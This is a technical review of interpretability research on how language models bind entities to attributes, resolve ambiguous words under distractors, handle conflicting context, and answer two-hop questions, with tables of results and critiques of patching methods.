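With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer near both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, as in "What does Ann love?", and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first, as in "Who loves pie?" For answers in the middle of a three-part group, the model used both.

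To describe the mixture, they fitted a formula that gives every group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group. For example, when the positional mechanism pointed to group 6 and the reflexive one to group 14, the model's scores formed a broad hump around 6 and a sharp peak at 14.

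They compared the formula's probabilities with those of Gemma 2 2B on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, always exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
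| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, the 95% agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. This score measures how well the formula predicts the patched model's probabilities, not how often the model answers correctly. An exact positional mechanism alone averages 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely, because it puts all its probability on a single group and is often wrong. The formula fits Qwen2.5-7B almost as well.

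The formula leaves out some interactions between the signals. The lexical signal gets stronger when it points near where the positional signal points, and weaker when it points near where the reflexive signal points. These effects are probably minor on average, since the formula fits well without them.

### Answers from neighbouring groups

When the patched model's answer matched none of the three predictions, it usually came from a group near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. If the copied label meant "tenth", the answer might come from the ninth or eleventh group, and more distant groups were less likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms would have found, the model had only the ordering label to use, and its errors were similarly scattered around the correct group.

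The labels for middle groups seem too similar to tell apart. A simple classifier could identify the first and last groups from the model's vectors, but the middle ones overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses labels whose vectors lie close together. The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for unpadded lists.

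These neighbouring answers come from experiments that make the mechanisms point to different groups or disable some of them. When two mechanisms pointed to the same group, Gemma 2 2B consistently answered correctly, and in the knockout experiments it got 98% right without any intervention. Neighbour errors should therefore be much rarer in normal use than in the patched runs.

Unmodified models make binding errors when a sentence puts two pairings on the same word. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and had them complete a sentence about who prepares or consumes what. The first "food" is the earliest word at which a model can connect Alice with preparing food, and the model also has to represent Bob's consuming food there.

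Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B regularly gave wrong answers. A model could score 75% by storing one of the two pairings on each object and guessing the other, so even that would not be a good score. Most models were nearly perfect when each pairing had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where a model can store each pairing on a different name.

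A model may match an attribute to the wrong entity even when its vectors contain the right information. Bogdan and Lindsey trained classifiers on Qwen3-32B's vectors for descriptions of eight characters. They found that the vectors for each character's description also encoded the previous character's trait, in a nearly separate set of directions. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a classifier could read Alice's height from the vectors at Bob's tokens. But when the model had to name the tall character, patching the vectors at Alice's tokens changed its answer, while patching those at Bob's had no effect. The model used the copy at Bob's tokens for other purposes, such as identifying who came after Alice.

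It is therefore plausible that models fail on the "food" sentence because they can't retrieve a second pairing from the same token. But the construction is rarer than the two controls, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got the "food" sentence right, but nobody has shown how, since outside researchers can't inspect their vectors.

### When the text changes the pairing

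Pairings can also change as a text goes on. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models a text in which box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. They then added an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, and asked what was in R. The swap can't change the earlier vectors, but the model could write a new, complete record of the boxes at the end of the instruction.

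This doesn't seem to be the main route in the four Gemma and Llama models tested, which keep the original pairings and apply the swap when they answer. If R has label 0 and S has label 1, a question about R leads to label 0, the swap changes it to 1, and the model retrieves the sock from its original place in the text. Patching the last token of the prompt had a stronger effect than patching the period that ends the swap instruction, and information about the sock came directly from the word "sock".

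Oh and Demberg traced this to a small set of heads. In Gemma-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of heads acts as the pointer in a lookback. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was in the first box listed, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79 points. In a control where only the objects differed, the score for the other prompt's object rose by 0.26, so the pattern determines where the model reads but doesn't carry content.

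This 2026 result independently confirms the lookback account in smaller models and on a different task. The label appears in both the queries and the keys in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

### From templates to ordinary text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sentences generated from templates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested text closer to ordinary writing. They chose at random among 12 phrasings for each group, which made no difference to their findings. They also put filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same when the text was ten times as long, but changed as they added more filler. At 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and ordering labels had nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except in the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why models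 often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

Unlike the filler, which had no people or objects to keep track of, ordinary text has many, and it gives the same person several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied short passages in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. A single label for Jose would apply to both Austin and Berlin, so it can't distinguish his birthplace from his current home.

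In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues found labels with two parts, one for the entity and one for the relation. For example, if Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation, it occupies cell (2, 2) of a grid. When they moved a city's vector across the plane that contains this grid, the model's score for that city was highest in the cell where it belonged. Disturbing the vectors along the directions of this plane sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. The grid remained when they changed the order in which later people's attributes appeared, so it records more than word order.

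The grid's location in the vector space depends on the subject matter. Directions learned from texts about one domain often worked poorly for reading the labels in another until Dai and colleagues corrected for the average difference between the two domains' vectors. They calculated this correction from vectors with the same labels in both domains, so part of the improvement may come from how the correction was calculated. Similarly, when Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the pointer appeared at almost the same layers as before but in clearly different directions.

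There is even less evidence from real documents. Dai and colleagues trained their method on synthetic passages, some of them paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini. In a standard collection of real documents, they could identify the grid in passages that resembled the training examples.

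## Reading a word before its meaning is settled

In September 2024, Lepori and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank, then asked whether there was water there. Gemini answered yes, because rivers have banks. When they asked whether John could make an ATM transaction "at this bank", Gemini again answered yes, because most banks have ATMs.

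Gemini used the right sense of "bank" in its first answer and the wrong one in its second. Lepori and colleagues explain such errors with the race conditions hypothesis. A model may compute a word's correct meaning only after attention has already moved information from that word to the question's tokens.

### Two processes and their order

In computing, a race condition is a fault in a system that runs two processes in parallel but works properly only if they finish in a certain order. Lepori and colleagues apply the idea to prompts with a subject, such as "bank", a cue that settles what the subject means, such as "fishing", and a question about the subject. In one process, the subject takes in the cue. In the other, the question's tokens take in the subject. The hypothesis makes two claims:

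1. The question's tokens read the subject within a critical window, a limited span of layers. Anything the subject takes in after the window has no effect on the answer.
2. Errors arise when the subject has not taken in the cue by then.

The comparison with a software race is loose, because the order of events in a transformer isn't random. In a software race, the order can depend on chance, such as which process the computer runs first, so the same program can work one day and fail the next. A transformer's layers always run in sequence, and the learned weights and the input determine at which layer each read takes place. The order therefore changes only if the text or the weights change.

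The Gemini exchange is an imperfect example of the hypothesis because Gemini's first reply had already mentioned rivers in words, so the right sense was available to every layer when the second question arrived. The hypothesis can still apply to "bank" in "this bank", because the model has to work out the sense of that word again, and later tokens in the question may attend to it too early. The experiments avoid this complication by using single prompts with no earlier replies.

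### Paired questions and irrelevant sentences

Lepori and colleagues wrote three sets of prompts, mainly for Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 42 layers.

| Set | Example of a cue | Paired questions | Question pairs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ambiguous words | "I am holding a fishing rod" | Is the bank a geographical feature? A financial institution? | 120 |
| Renamed capitals | Egypt's capital is now Beirut instead of Cairo | Is the capital named Beirut? Cairo? | 741 |
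| 40 professions | The soldier is somebody's grandfather | Is the soldier a man? A woman? | 240 |

They made the task harder by adding up to five distractors, random sentences from Wikipedia placed before or after the cue. In one prompt, "I am at the zoo" is followed by a sentence about college basketball and then "I see a seal", and the question is whether the seal is an emblem. Some distractors are only fragments, such as "Mr."

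The model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so always answering yes scores zero and guessing each answer scores 25%. But a model that ignored the cue and always chose a word's more common sense would score zero on the renamed capitals and 50% on the ambiguous words, because each ambiguous word appears with a cue for each of its two senses.

In the second and third sets, the relevant mention of the subject is the one in the question. The cue mentions Egypt before it gives the new capital, so the causal mask keeps the capital's name out of the vector at the first "Egypt", and only the vector at the second mention can contain it.

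Without distractors, the model was nearly perfect. Its accuracy fell sharply on all three sets as the number of distractors rose, although even the longest prompts had only 100 to 200 tokens. For the rest of the study, Lepori and colleagues chose a number and placement of distractors that brought accuracy as near to 50% as possible, so that they could detect both increases and decreases. They did the same for an older model, Llama-2-13b-chat.

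| Set | Gemma-2-9b-it: distractors | Gemma-2-9b-it: accuracy | Llama-2-13b-chat: distractors | Llama-2-13b-chat: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 3 | 50.0% | 5 | 50.8% |
| Renamed capitals | 1 | 49.0% | 1 | 34.8% |
| Professions | 1 | 85.0% | 5 | 57.9% |

Gemma failed on half the renamed-capital pairs, even though the single distractor came before the cue and the cue was next to the question. On the professions, Gemma was already accurate enough that any repair could add at most 15 points.

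### Evidence for a critical window

Lepori and colleagues first summed the attention that all later tokens pay to the subject at each layer. In all three sets, the total peaked in the middle layers. In a test on the 26-layer Gemma-2-2b-it, attention to the subject was high from about layer 7 to layer 18, but two other measures put the end of the critical window near layer 10. Attention weights can therefore be misleading, because the heads apparently keep attending to the subject after it has stopped mattering.

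The first of those measures uses the logit lens at the last token. At each layer ℓ, they calculated

d(ℓ) = score of "yes" − score of "no"

and compared its average for questions the model went on to answer correctly with its average for those it got wrong, keeping questions whose answer is yes apart from those whose answer is no. In Gemma-2-9b-it, the two averages were about the same until roughly layer 20 and then separated.

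This is a difference between groups of prompts, and it is not enough to predict an individual answer at layer 20. In the first half of the network, d leaned towards "no" for every kind of question. From about layer 20 to layer 30, it leaned towards "yes", though less strongly when the model was going to answer no. The sign of d reliably indicated the model's answer only in the last several layers.

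The second measure is attention knockout, applied to five layers at a time. Accuracy fell when Lepori and colleagues blocked all other tokens from attending to the cue, and rose when they blocked attention to the distractors instead. In both Gemma and Llama-2, these effects occurred only in roughly the first half of the layers.

The knockout is the best evidence for the window because it changes the model's answers. But it shows when information leaves the cue, which is not quite the first claim. It blocked both the subject and the question's tokens from attending to the cue, so the question may have taken some of the information directly from the cue. A more direct test would block only the question's attention to the subject. The hypothesis predicts these results, but a model whose question tokens relied mostly on the cue could also produce them.

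The window ended near the midpoint in both Gemma models, around layer 20 of 42 and layer 10 of 26. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the window may grow with the number of layers. Deeper models would then have more time to contextualize a word, which could partly explain why they use context better. Two models from one family are too few to establish this.

### When the right sense appears

To test the second claim, about what the subject's vector holds at each layer, Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes on the ambiguous words. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about X X X", inserted the vector in place of each X at layer 3, and had the model continue a sentence beginning "In this context, the word refers to". Another language model, PaLM 2, judged which sense the continuation described.

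| Word and intended sense | Layer 0 or 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bow (ribbon) | A weapon | A weapon | A decorative knot |
| Spring (source of water) | A framework for the Java programming language | The season | A natural source of water |
| Club (building) | An online game, Club Penguin | A social club | A nightclub |

In these examples, the vector represents a common but wrong sense of the word for several layers before it represents the right one. A question token that attends to "spring" at layer 6 would pick up the season sense.

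Across the whole set, distractors delayed the right sense. Question pairs that the model failed were also less likely to reach the right sense at any layer, and some never did. This only partly fits the second claim, because information from a cue never reaching a word is a different problem from it arriving too late. Changing the order of reading would not help if the word's final vector still had the wrong sense.

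The method leaves some doubt about individual cases. Lepori and colleagues counted a pair as settled from the first layer at which the generated text gave the right sense, even if later layers lost it, so one false match could make a word seem to settle early. An uninformative continuation could hide a sense that the vector contained and make the word seem to settle late.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the heads that bring the cue to the ambiguous word, using sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, most heads that attended strongly from "lamb" to the adjective were in layers 1 to 4, and some were in the last three layers. Removing the selected heads made the model worse at separating the senses. The effect was larger in the much smaller Pythia-14M, where one head in the third layer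 gave the adjective an average attention weight of 0.76.

Extra words between the cue and the noun could also interfere. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of", as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", the small model's heads were sensitive to the change in position. Several heads in the larger model were more robust. If a model relies on a head that mostly finds nearby cues, information from a distant cue has to reach the noun by another route, which may take more layers.

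There is weaker evidence from larger models that a word's sense settles about halfway through the layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the vectors for a word in two contexts and finds them furthest apart in the middle layers of GPT-2-small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. However, some of the sentences make the sense clear only after the word, as in "The bank of the river was muddy". Under the causal mask, the vector at "bank" can't reflect "river" in that sentence, so part of the measured distance must come from other differences between the two contexts.

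### Replacing the subject's vector

If the subject's vector causes the errors, a better vector should correct them. Lepori and colleagues tested this with three replacement vectors and a random-noise control.

| Method | Vector inserted at the subject | Layers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-patching | From the same question without distractors | The same layer in both runs, every second layer in the lower half | Reliable gains on all three sets |
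| Back-patching | From a higher layer of the same run | 11 source layers in the upper half, 11 targets in the lower half | Gain of over 30 points on ambiguous words |
| Frozen back-patching | The same, held fixed from the target layer up to the source layer | As for back-patching | Similar gains |
| Noise | The original vector with small random changes | Every second layer in the lower half, 20 attempts at each | Very small gains |

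Cross-patching shows that the subject's vector matters, because replacing it with one formed without the distractors is often enough to produce the right answers, even though the distractors remain in the rest of the prompt. This doesn't show that the original vector incorporated the cue too late, since the result would be the same if it had never incorporated the cue. Lepori and colleagues patched only the lower half of the network. Patching the upper half would have tested the critical window directly, because a patch there should come too late to help.

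Back-patching is a better test of timing because the replacement vector comes from the same run, with the same distractors. If patching a vector from layer 25 into layer 6 repairs the answer, the model had computed something useful at layer 25 but had not used it when processing the question. The highest possible gain on the ambiguous words was 50 points, so back-patching repaired more than 60% of the failed pairs. The remaining failures may include words that the model never resolved to the right sense.

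Frozen back-patching tests whether the answer improves only because the layers in between process the vector a second time. It reinserts the vector at every layer from 6 to 25, so those layers cannot change it and the question's tokens read the same finished vector throughout. The gains were similar to those from ordinary back-patching, which is strong evidence that extra computation at the subject is not the main reason the answer improves.

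Processing the moved vector again does contribute in some cases. Frozen back-patching did worse than ordinary back-patching when the target was layer 2 or 4. Vectors from layers 21 to 29 in particular seemed to benefit from being processed again after being moved to those early layers.

### How much the layer search inflates the result

The large gain depends on a search in which Lepori and colleagues tried 121 combinations of source and target layers on each question pair and counted the pair as repaired if any combination worked. No single combination came close to a 30-point gain when applied to all the ambiguous words. Many gave modest gains, and moving a vector into the lowest layers often made results worse.

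Two features of the design limit the inflation. First, the same combination had to correct both questions in a pair, so a disturbance that pushes the model towards "yes" would fix one answer and spoil the other. Second, the noise control achieved little despite more than 200 attempts per question pair, so a large number of attempts is not enough by itself.

But the noise was mild, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of each number in the vector. Back-patching replaces the whole vector, often with one from more than 20 layers higher. Because each ambiguous word in the test has only two senses, a disturbance strong enough to move the model off the wrong sense could easily leave it with the right one. Vectors from high layers of unrelated prompts would be a fairer control.

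Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, ran that kind of control on SmolLM3-3B, using two-step questions about days of the week. Serval retested the two best pairs of layers on 420 questions, where one beat the control by 8.8 points and the other by 2.8. On another 420 questions, the first pair's advantage disappeared and the second beat the control by 8.6 points. The task and the patched position differ from those of Lepori and colleagues, but the reversal shows that the best pair of layers can change from one set of questions to another.

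The need to search may also have an innocent explanation. Lepori and colleagues suspect that different words settle at different layers, and that the model reads them at different layers for different questions, so no fixed combination of layers would suit them all. Confirming this would require predicting the right layers for a new prompt, for example from the layer at which Patchscopes first yields the right sense, and then showing that patching there works better than elsewhere.

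Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can use the repair in practice without such a prediction, because an engineer would need to know in advance which word to patch and which layers to use. In their experiments, they knew the subject of every question and checked each attempt against the right answer.

### Distractors as a cause of delay

Distractors might harm the model without changing the order of reading, through dilution: they can take some of the attention weight that would otherwise go to the cue. The knockout results also fit this explanation, because blocking the distractors returns that weight to the cue.

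Dilution can also cause lateness. Suppose "bank" needs one unit of information from "fishing" before its sense is clear, and takes in a quarter of a unit per layer from layer 5 onwards. Its sense settles at layer 8. If distractors halve the weight on "fishing", "bank" takes in only an eighth of a unit per layer and settles at layer 12. A question that reads "bank" at layer 10 would have got the right sense without the distractors, but now it reads too early and gets the wrong one.

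If the dilution is so strong that "bank" never collects a whole unit, back-patching from a high layer should fail, while cross-patching from a prompt without distractors should still work. Comparing the two repairs on each failed question would therefore help distinguish words whose meaning settles late from words whose meaning never settles. Lepori and colleagues report the gains for each set as a whole, so their results don't allow that comparison.

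### When the context contradicts a stored fact

The renamed capitals add a complication because the model's weights store a competing answer. When the question mentions Egypt, the MLPs at that position can add "Cairo" to the vector, as they would in ordinary factual recall. The model has to use the cue and also keep the stored fact from determining its output.

An experiment with newer models suggests that timing matters here too. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about the same subject. They used only facts that the model could recall when nothing contradicted them. When the question named the subject, models usually followed the false statement. When the researchers blocked the name's tokens from attending to that statement, the answers shifted strongly towards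 the stored fact. Restoring the original MLP outputs at the name removed most of this shift.

So early attention to the context seems to work partly by preventing the MLPs from recalling the stored fact. If that attention comes too late, the MLPs have already added the fact to the vector at the same position. This dependence on timing would explain why a capital can be harder to override than a word sense.

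Other researchers explain such errors without referring to order. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work that attributed failures to use the context to heads that don't retain what they attended to and to MLPs that overwrite the context with stored knowledge. Experiments on world capitals in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also suggest that heads don't divide neatly into those that favour the context and those that favour memory. Half of the most influential "context heads" switched to favouring memory when the researchers presented the contradiction in a more coherent text.

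These explanations and the race conditions hypothesis can both be true. An MLP may overwrite the context because the context arrived late or because the MLP's output is stronger. The gains from back-patching on renamed capitals suggest that late arrival causes at least some of the errors, though the same reservation about the layer search applies.

### Subjects that take longer to recognize

Pictures offer another way to test the hypothesis. A model that accepts images turns each picture into a series of vectors, which pass through the same layers as the text. The model identifies the Eiffel Tower from its name within a few layers, but may need many more to identify it from a photograph. If late identification causes errors, models should ignore the context more often when a question uses a picture of its subject instead of a name.

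Paraselli and colleagues found this in most of the models they tested, though not for every kind of fact. The table gives the share of answers that followed the stored fact instead of the text, for some kinds of fact with large gaps and for one model with almost no gap.

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
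| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Artist of a work | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 25.9% | 74.5% |

They then copied the picture's vectors from a layer in the upper half of the network into the first layer. When the source layer was late enough, the share of stored answers fell close to the level for named subjects in all three models they patched. Each time, they used one source layer for all the questions, so this result doesn't depend on a separate search for each question.

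It has a different weakness. Damage to the picture from the patch could also reduce the share of stored answers, because the model would lack the information that identifies the question's subject and would have little to use except the false statement. Inserting the vectors of an unrelated picture would show how much of the reduction comes from damage alone.

The gap between pictured and named subjects also remained when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. It was 16 points in Gemma-3-12B, 27 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. This is hard to explain by lateness alone, because once a model has written "Eiffel Tower", it should treat the tower like any other named subject.

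Two studies of related failures disagree about how well the repair works. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used back-patching on five tasks that models do better with text than with pictures, such as counting objects. They chose one setting of layers for each model and task. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. To test whether extra computation alone explained the gain, they applied similar patches to the text versions, which gained less in about 79% of cases. The improvement is real, but it is far smaller than the 30 points possible when the layers are searched separately for each question pair.

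Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, studied factual questions about pictured objects, such as which country a glacier is in. Models of the LLaVA type, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, did much worse when shown the picture than the original language model did when given the object's name. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, while its original language model scored 30%. Classifiers could identify the pictured object only from the middle or late layers of these models, too late for the early MLPs that recall facts. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, classifiers could identify the object from the early layers, and the drop in score was small or absent.

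The timing therefore matches the errors across models. But back-patching with fixed layers recovered only 13% of the lost accuracy in the LLaVA models. Inserting the early MLP outputs of the original language model recovered 35% at well-chosen positions and 16% at random ones. The random version did about as well as back-patching, which suggests that a late vector is often the wrong input for the lower layers. Venhoff and colleagues have better evidence that timing explains the errors than that back-patching fixes them.

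The order of picture and question also matters. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines cases that InternVL2-8B gets right when the picture comes first and wrong when the question comes first. Patching vectors from the picture-first run into the question-first run corrected many of these answers, but only in a narrow band of middle layers. Patches before layer 17 had little effect. Qwen3-VL showed a similar pattern. This supports the idea that a limited range of middle layers determines such answers, but it doesn't show that the failures come from reading too early.

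### Newer models

The original study's main model dates from 2024, and these errors have since become much rarer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives a later version of the fishing example. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash advised a man named Fred on footwear for a river bank, then said he would very likely find an ATM there. The model sometimes answered correctly, and Mozer and colleagues report that newer and more powerful models are much less susceptible to the error.

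The best models now make few mistakes with ordinary word senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares 57 models and finds that the leading ones choose the right dictionary sense about 95% of the time, with a best score of 95.6%. Errors in the answer key are now common enough to affect the ranking. The test is easier in two ways than the prompts Gemma-2 failed on, since it gives the model a list of senses to choose from and doesn't surround the word with distractors.

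Newer models also usually follow a statement in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. In a 2026 test described in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single contradicting source at least 94% of the time, whether their confidence in the learned fact was high or low.

Mozer and colleagues maintain that the underlying limit remains, and they argue for recurrent connections to remove it. The improvement is compatible with their view, because training may have taught newer models to settle the meanings of common words earlier, or to read the cue directly from the question. A model that reasons in words before it answers can also write "river bank" first, which helps even if the meaning of the original "bank" is still settled as late as before.

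## Questions that need two facts in sequence

In the fishing example, the text contained everything the model needed to work out what "bank" meant. The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't mention John Lennon, so the model has to recall his name from its weights and then use it to recall a second fact. Researchers call each recalled fact a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

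### The proposed route

Biran and colleagues propose that models answer such questions in three stages:

1. In the lower layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to encode Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention at "is" copies information about Lennon from "Imagine".
3. In the upper layers, the model combines Lennon with "spouse" at the last token and recalls Yoko Ono.

The first stage is ordinary single-fact recall, but the third is harder. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the lower MLPs can add facts about Lennon at his name before attention moves information from there to the last token. In the two-hop question, information about Lennon reaches "is" only partway up the network, and the remaining layers have to supply his wife's name.

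Suppose a 32-layer model can recall Lennon's marriage only in layers 5 to 12. If the vector at "Imagine" encodes Lennon by layer 8, layers 9 to 12 can still add Yoko Ono there, because "spouse of" comes before "Imagine" in the question. If the vector doesn't encode Lennon until layer 13, no remaining layer can recall the marriage at any position. The model then fails, even though it can answer each half of the question separately.

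### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step.

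They checked the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate state and not only on the shortcut.

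This example is still only one prompt, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a larger test on 50 two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The researchers swapped the direction for the unstated intermediate answer with the direction for another answer from the same category. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

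In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate answers took effect about 17 percent earlier than exchanging the final answers directly, so the model uses the intermediate answer before it has computed the final one. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

The steps can also follow one another at a single position. When Opus 4.5 processed "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the top lens reading at the last token was first 21, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. The second and third steps don't require any information to move between positions.

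### 82,020 questions and two filters

Biran and colleagues studied why models fail at questions whose parts they can answer. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

A model can give the right answer without any intermediate step. It might name a famous spouse regardless of the song, or it might have seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together so often in training that it connects them directly. Biran and colleagues therefore gave each model two shortened versions of every question, in this case "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model answered either one correctly, they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions per model.

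These filters catch a shortcut only if it is strong enough to produce the answer alone. A weaker association could still determine the answer when combined with the rest of the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use a stricter rule that excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

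From the remaining questions, Biran and colleagues drew two groups for each model. In the first, the model answered the two-hop question correctly and could also name the performer. In the second, it could answer both single questions but failed the two-hop question. Each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

The results fit the proposed order. In every model, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the subject's last token, on average, at least three layers before it found the final answer at the prompt's last token. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, for example, the averages were layers 8.9 and 13.5. The predicted word also ranked first in the MLPs' output more often than in attention's output, in 68.5% of LLaMA 2 13B's correct answers compared with 28.8%. This suggests that the upper MLPs often recall the second fact at the last token, rather than attention copying it from another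 position.

### Is the bridge entity really late?

If the model fails because it identifies the bridge entity too late, the entity should appear at a higher layer in failures than in successes. Biran and colleagues report that it generally does, but their averages show this only in some models. They also report that information leaves the subject earlier in failures.

| Model (layers) | Bridge found at subject: successes | Bridge found at subject: failures | Transfer detected: successes | Transfer detected: failures |
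|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

LLaMA 3 8B fits the hypothesis well. The bridge entity appears before the transfer when the model answers correctly and after it when the model fails. But its three-layer delay in failures is the only large one. In LLaMA 3 70B, the delay is about two layers out of 80, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures than in successes. Biran and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences may be noise.

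The earlier transfer is more consistent, occurring in five of the six models. This result may come partly from the looser criterion for failures, which counted any change in the model's text after a knockout as a detected transfer.

The averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 8B, those questions made up 54% of the successes and 54% of the failures. In most of the models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity nearly as often in failures as in successes. Many failures must therefore have some cause other than the model not identifying the bridge entity.

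The gap is much wider for the final answer, which Patchscopes found at the last token in 71% to 86% of successes and 33% to 65% of failures. Its presence in failures is odd, because the model then outputs a different answer. Later layers may have overridden the right answer, or Patchscopes may have produced it, because inserting a vector from a high layer into a low layer of the second prompt gives the model another chance to recall the second fact.

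### What back-patching corrects

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, where a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. The table shows these figures alongside the delay of the bridge entity in failures.

| Model | Delay of bridge entity in failures | Corrected by patching the subject | Corrected by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.2 layers | 41% | 42% |
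| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.3 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 3.0 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 2.1 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.5 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 1.3 | 63% | 62% |

The 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B, whose failures show no delay. LLaMA 3 8B has the longest delay and one of the lowest rates of correction at the subject. Six models are too few to establish a relationship, and the deeper ones have more pairs of layers to search. Still, if back-patching worked by making up for a late bridge entity, it should help most where the bridge entity is latest.

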